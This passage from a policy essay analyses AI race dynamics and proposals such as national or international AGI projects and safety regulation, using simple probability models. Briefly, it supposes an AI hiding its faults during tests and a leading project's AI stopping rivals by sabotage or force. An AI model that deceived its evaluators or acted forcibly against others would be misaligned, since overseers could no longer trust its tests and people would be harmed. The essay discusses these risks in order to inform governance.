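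One experiment weakly supports the idea that competition matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

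The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. When they then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. If companies behave similarly, money that puts a careful project in the lead may make that project safer but also cause its rivals to take more risks.

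*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments could face the same temptation. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival country.

### Who stops the second project?

Several newer proposals try to give a careful project more time or fewer rivals. Each also has to deal with the problem Hibbard raised in 2006 of what happens when somebody else later builds an unsafe AI.

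**A single national project** would end the race at home. A government could merge the leading companies and forbid anyone else to train frontier models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes with great uncertainty that this would probably do more harm than good. Pooling the companies' chips might increase the American lead over China and leave more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own companies and trying harder to steal American models. American leaders might also find it politically harder to pause a project they had created to beat China.

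The race model shows how the benefit could disappear. If five moderately hostile companies (*e* = 0.5) become two bitterly hostile national projects (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. The American government could stop a second project inside the United States but would have no authority over the Chinese one.

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would be close to the president, so a small group might use its AI to seize permanent control. Forethought thinks governments could instead regulate several companies to reduce the race between them.

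**An international project** would share this power among countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with some countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country could switch off the project's data centres.

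Under this proposal, members would ban all frontier training outside the organisation to prevent a second project. Countries that did not join but agreed to stop such training would receive cheap access to the AI and a share of the profits. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The favoured project would therefore depend on enforcement from the start, and its members would need some way to detect secret training, such as tracking chips. Losing trade might do little to deter China, which already faces export controls.

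The original Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964, soon lost its monopoly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. This competition was good for customers, but if an AI project's safety depended on a monopoly, similar competition would make it less safe.

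**Spending a lead on safety** means a country slows down as much as it can without letting its rivals overtake it. Lifland would first pause AI research and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, the United States would continue as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

A lead of 6 to 12 months is short, since Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The lead could grow, though by how much is uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and worse methods to steal. Once the lead runs out, somebody still has to stop the Chinese project or persuade China to make it safe.

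**A safer design** might reduce the danger without making one developer more powerful. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things rather than pursue goals of its own. It could also check other AIs' plans and block dangerous ones. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' advice to favour some technical approaches over others. But this check would protect people only from AIs whose developers use it, and a company that wanted a more independent AI could leave the check out unless a law required it.

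The original idea of a favoured path relied on the first AI to control the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a modern version, in which the first project gains power so quickly that it can stop its rivals by "sabotage, persuasion or force". This would remove the need for a treaty, but the project and its AI would have to do the enforcing. It would also require the project's AI to improve much too quickly for competitors to keep up.

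### Multiplying the chances

A favoured path succeeds only if its approach is safe, it comes first, and someone or something contains the unsafe projects that follow. If *a*, *f* and *c* are the chances of these three things, each given that the previous ones have happened, then:

chance of success = a × f × c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the approach has a 0.5 chance of being safe and a 0.4 chance of coming first, and that there is a 0.8 chance that later projects are contained. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.16, much lower than any one of them.

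| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| The approach is certain to be safe | 1 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| The project is certain to come first | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Later projects are certain to be contained | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Containment is unlikely to work | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Extra safety work slows the project | 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.14 |

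Even a project that was certain to win would succeed less than half the time. For an overall chance of 0.5, all three numbers would have to be about 0.79. In the last row, safety work makes the approach more reliable but lets rivals overtake the project, so the project would have had a slightly better chance with less safety work. Rules that made rivals do the same work would remove this conflict.

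Funding several approaches can be better than funding one, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a funder supports two approaches, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being safe. The chance that at least one is safe is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If researchers can find out which one is safe before anyone builds a dangerous system, the funder can move all the money to it. However, splitting the money at the beginning probably makes the funded researchers less likely to come first. If their chance of coming first falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the overall chance of success is 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18, slightly better than the 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a single approach. If it falls below about 0.27, funding one approach is better.

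The advantage shrinks if both approaches might fail for the same reason:

| How similar the risks are | Chance that at least one approach is safe | Chance of coming first needed to beat one approach |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.32 |
| Completely shared | 0.5 | 0.40 |

It also disappears if nobody can tell which approach is safe. Whichever approach wins then has a 0.5 chance of being safe, as before. Yudkowsky thinks this problem is likely, because methods that work on weaker AIs may fail on superhuman ones, and a clever AI might hide its faults during tests. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to expect much from a wider choice of approaches.

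Competition between AI companies does not guarantee a variety of approaches. The leading companies all train large neural networks by broadly similar methods, so the public faces the danger of a race between many teams without much protection against a mistake they all share. A funder could avoid this by supporting different approaches at the research stage and letting only one or two proceed to frontier training, but this would again require a rule to make everyone else accept that choice.

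### How support and regulation could work together

The calculation so far counts success only when the favoured project wins, but a rival's AI might also be safe. Suppose it has a 0.2 chance of being safe. The rivals come first with probability 0.6, so they add 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.10, which brings the total chance of success to about 0.26. If a law raised the rivals' chance of being safe to 0.5, the total would be 0.40. Guaranteeing that the favoured project came first would give the same result. Raising everyone's standards is more attractive for a government that is unsure which company to trust.

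In the race model, companies themselves could benefit from such a law. With five teams, enmity of 1 and no rule, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. Its expected value is its one in five chance of winning times its safety level, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a law made every team choose 0.9, all would slow down by the same amount, so each would still have a one in five chance of winning. Its expected value would rise to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

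The teams would still need someone to enforce the rule. If one team secretly cut its safety to 0.55 while the others obeyed, its chance of winning would rise from 20 to 55 per cent and its expected value from 0.18 to 0.30. A promise is therefore not enough, even among teams that all prefer the rule to a race. Inspections would help, but publishing the results could make the race worse by showing each team how close its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues note, though, that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. A regulator could collect detailed reports and publish only whether each company had met the standard.

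Research can make regulation better in turn. Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to name an enforceable rule was hard to meet partly because nobody had a safe design to require. Car safety benefited both from paying for an invention and from requiring people to use it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. In Britain, only about 40 per cent of drivers and front-seat passengers wore a belt before the law required it in 1983, and the figure then rose above 90 per cent.

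AI policy has followed this pattern in a small way. Companies wrote voluntary safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and California made them compulsory for the largest developers in 2025. Amodei now proposes a law that would limit how quickly AI can improve itself and require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He has an obvious interest in rules that suit Anthropic, as Karpf's criticism implies, but a careful company also has a good reason to want its less careful rivals to follow the same rules.

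Regulation could also give safety research time to produce results. Chip tracking might gain four to eight years, which is too short for a permanent ban but could be long enough for well-funded researchers to make real progress on safety. Governments could then require any safer methods they developed. If the research failed, officials would at least know more about the problem when they decided whether to restrict research as well.

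Landau-Taylor doubts that any of this would happen. He argues that a government convinced of AI's importance will develop it for military purposes instead of restraining it, and that nobody has explained why slower progress would lead to wiser decisions. Safety research is a reasonable answer to his objection to delay, provided governments and companies use the time for it. His warning about the military is harder to answer, because the European and Californian laws, with their exemptions, would do little to make a secret military project safe.
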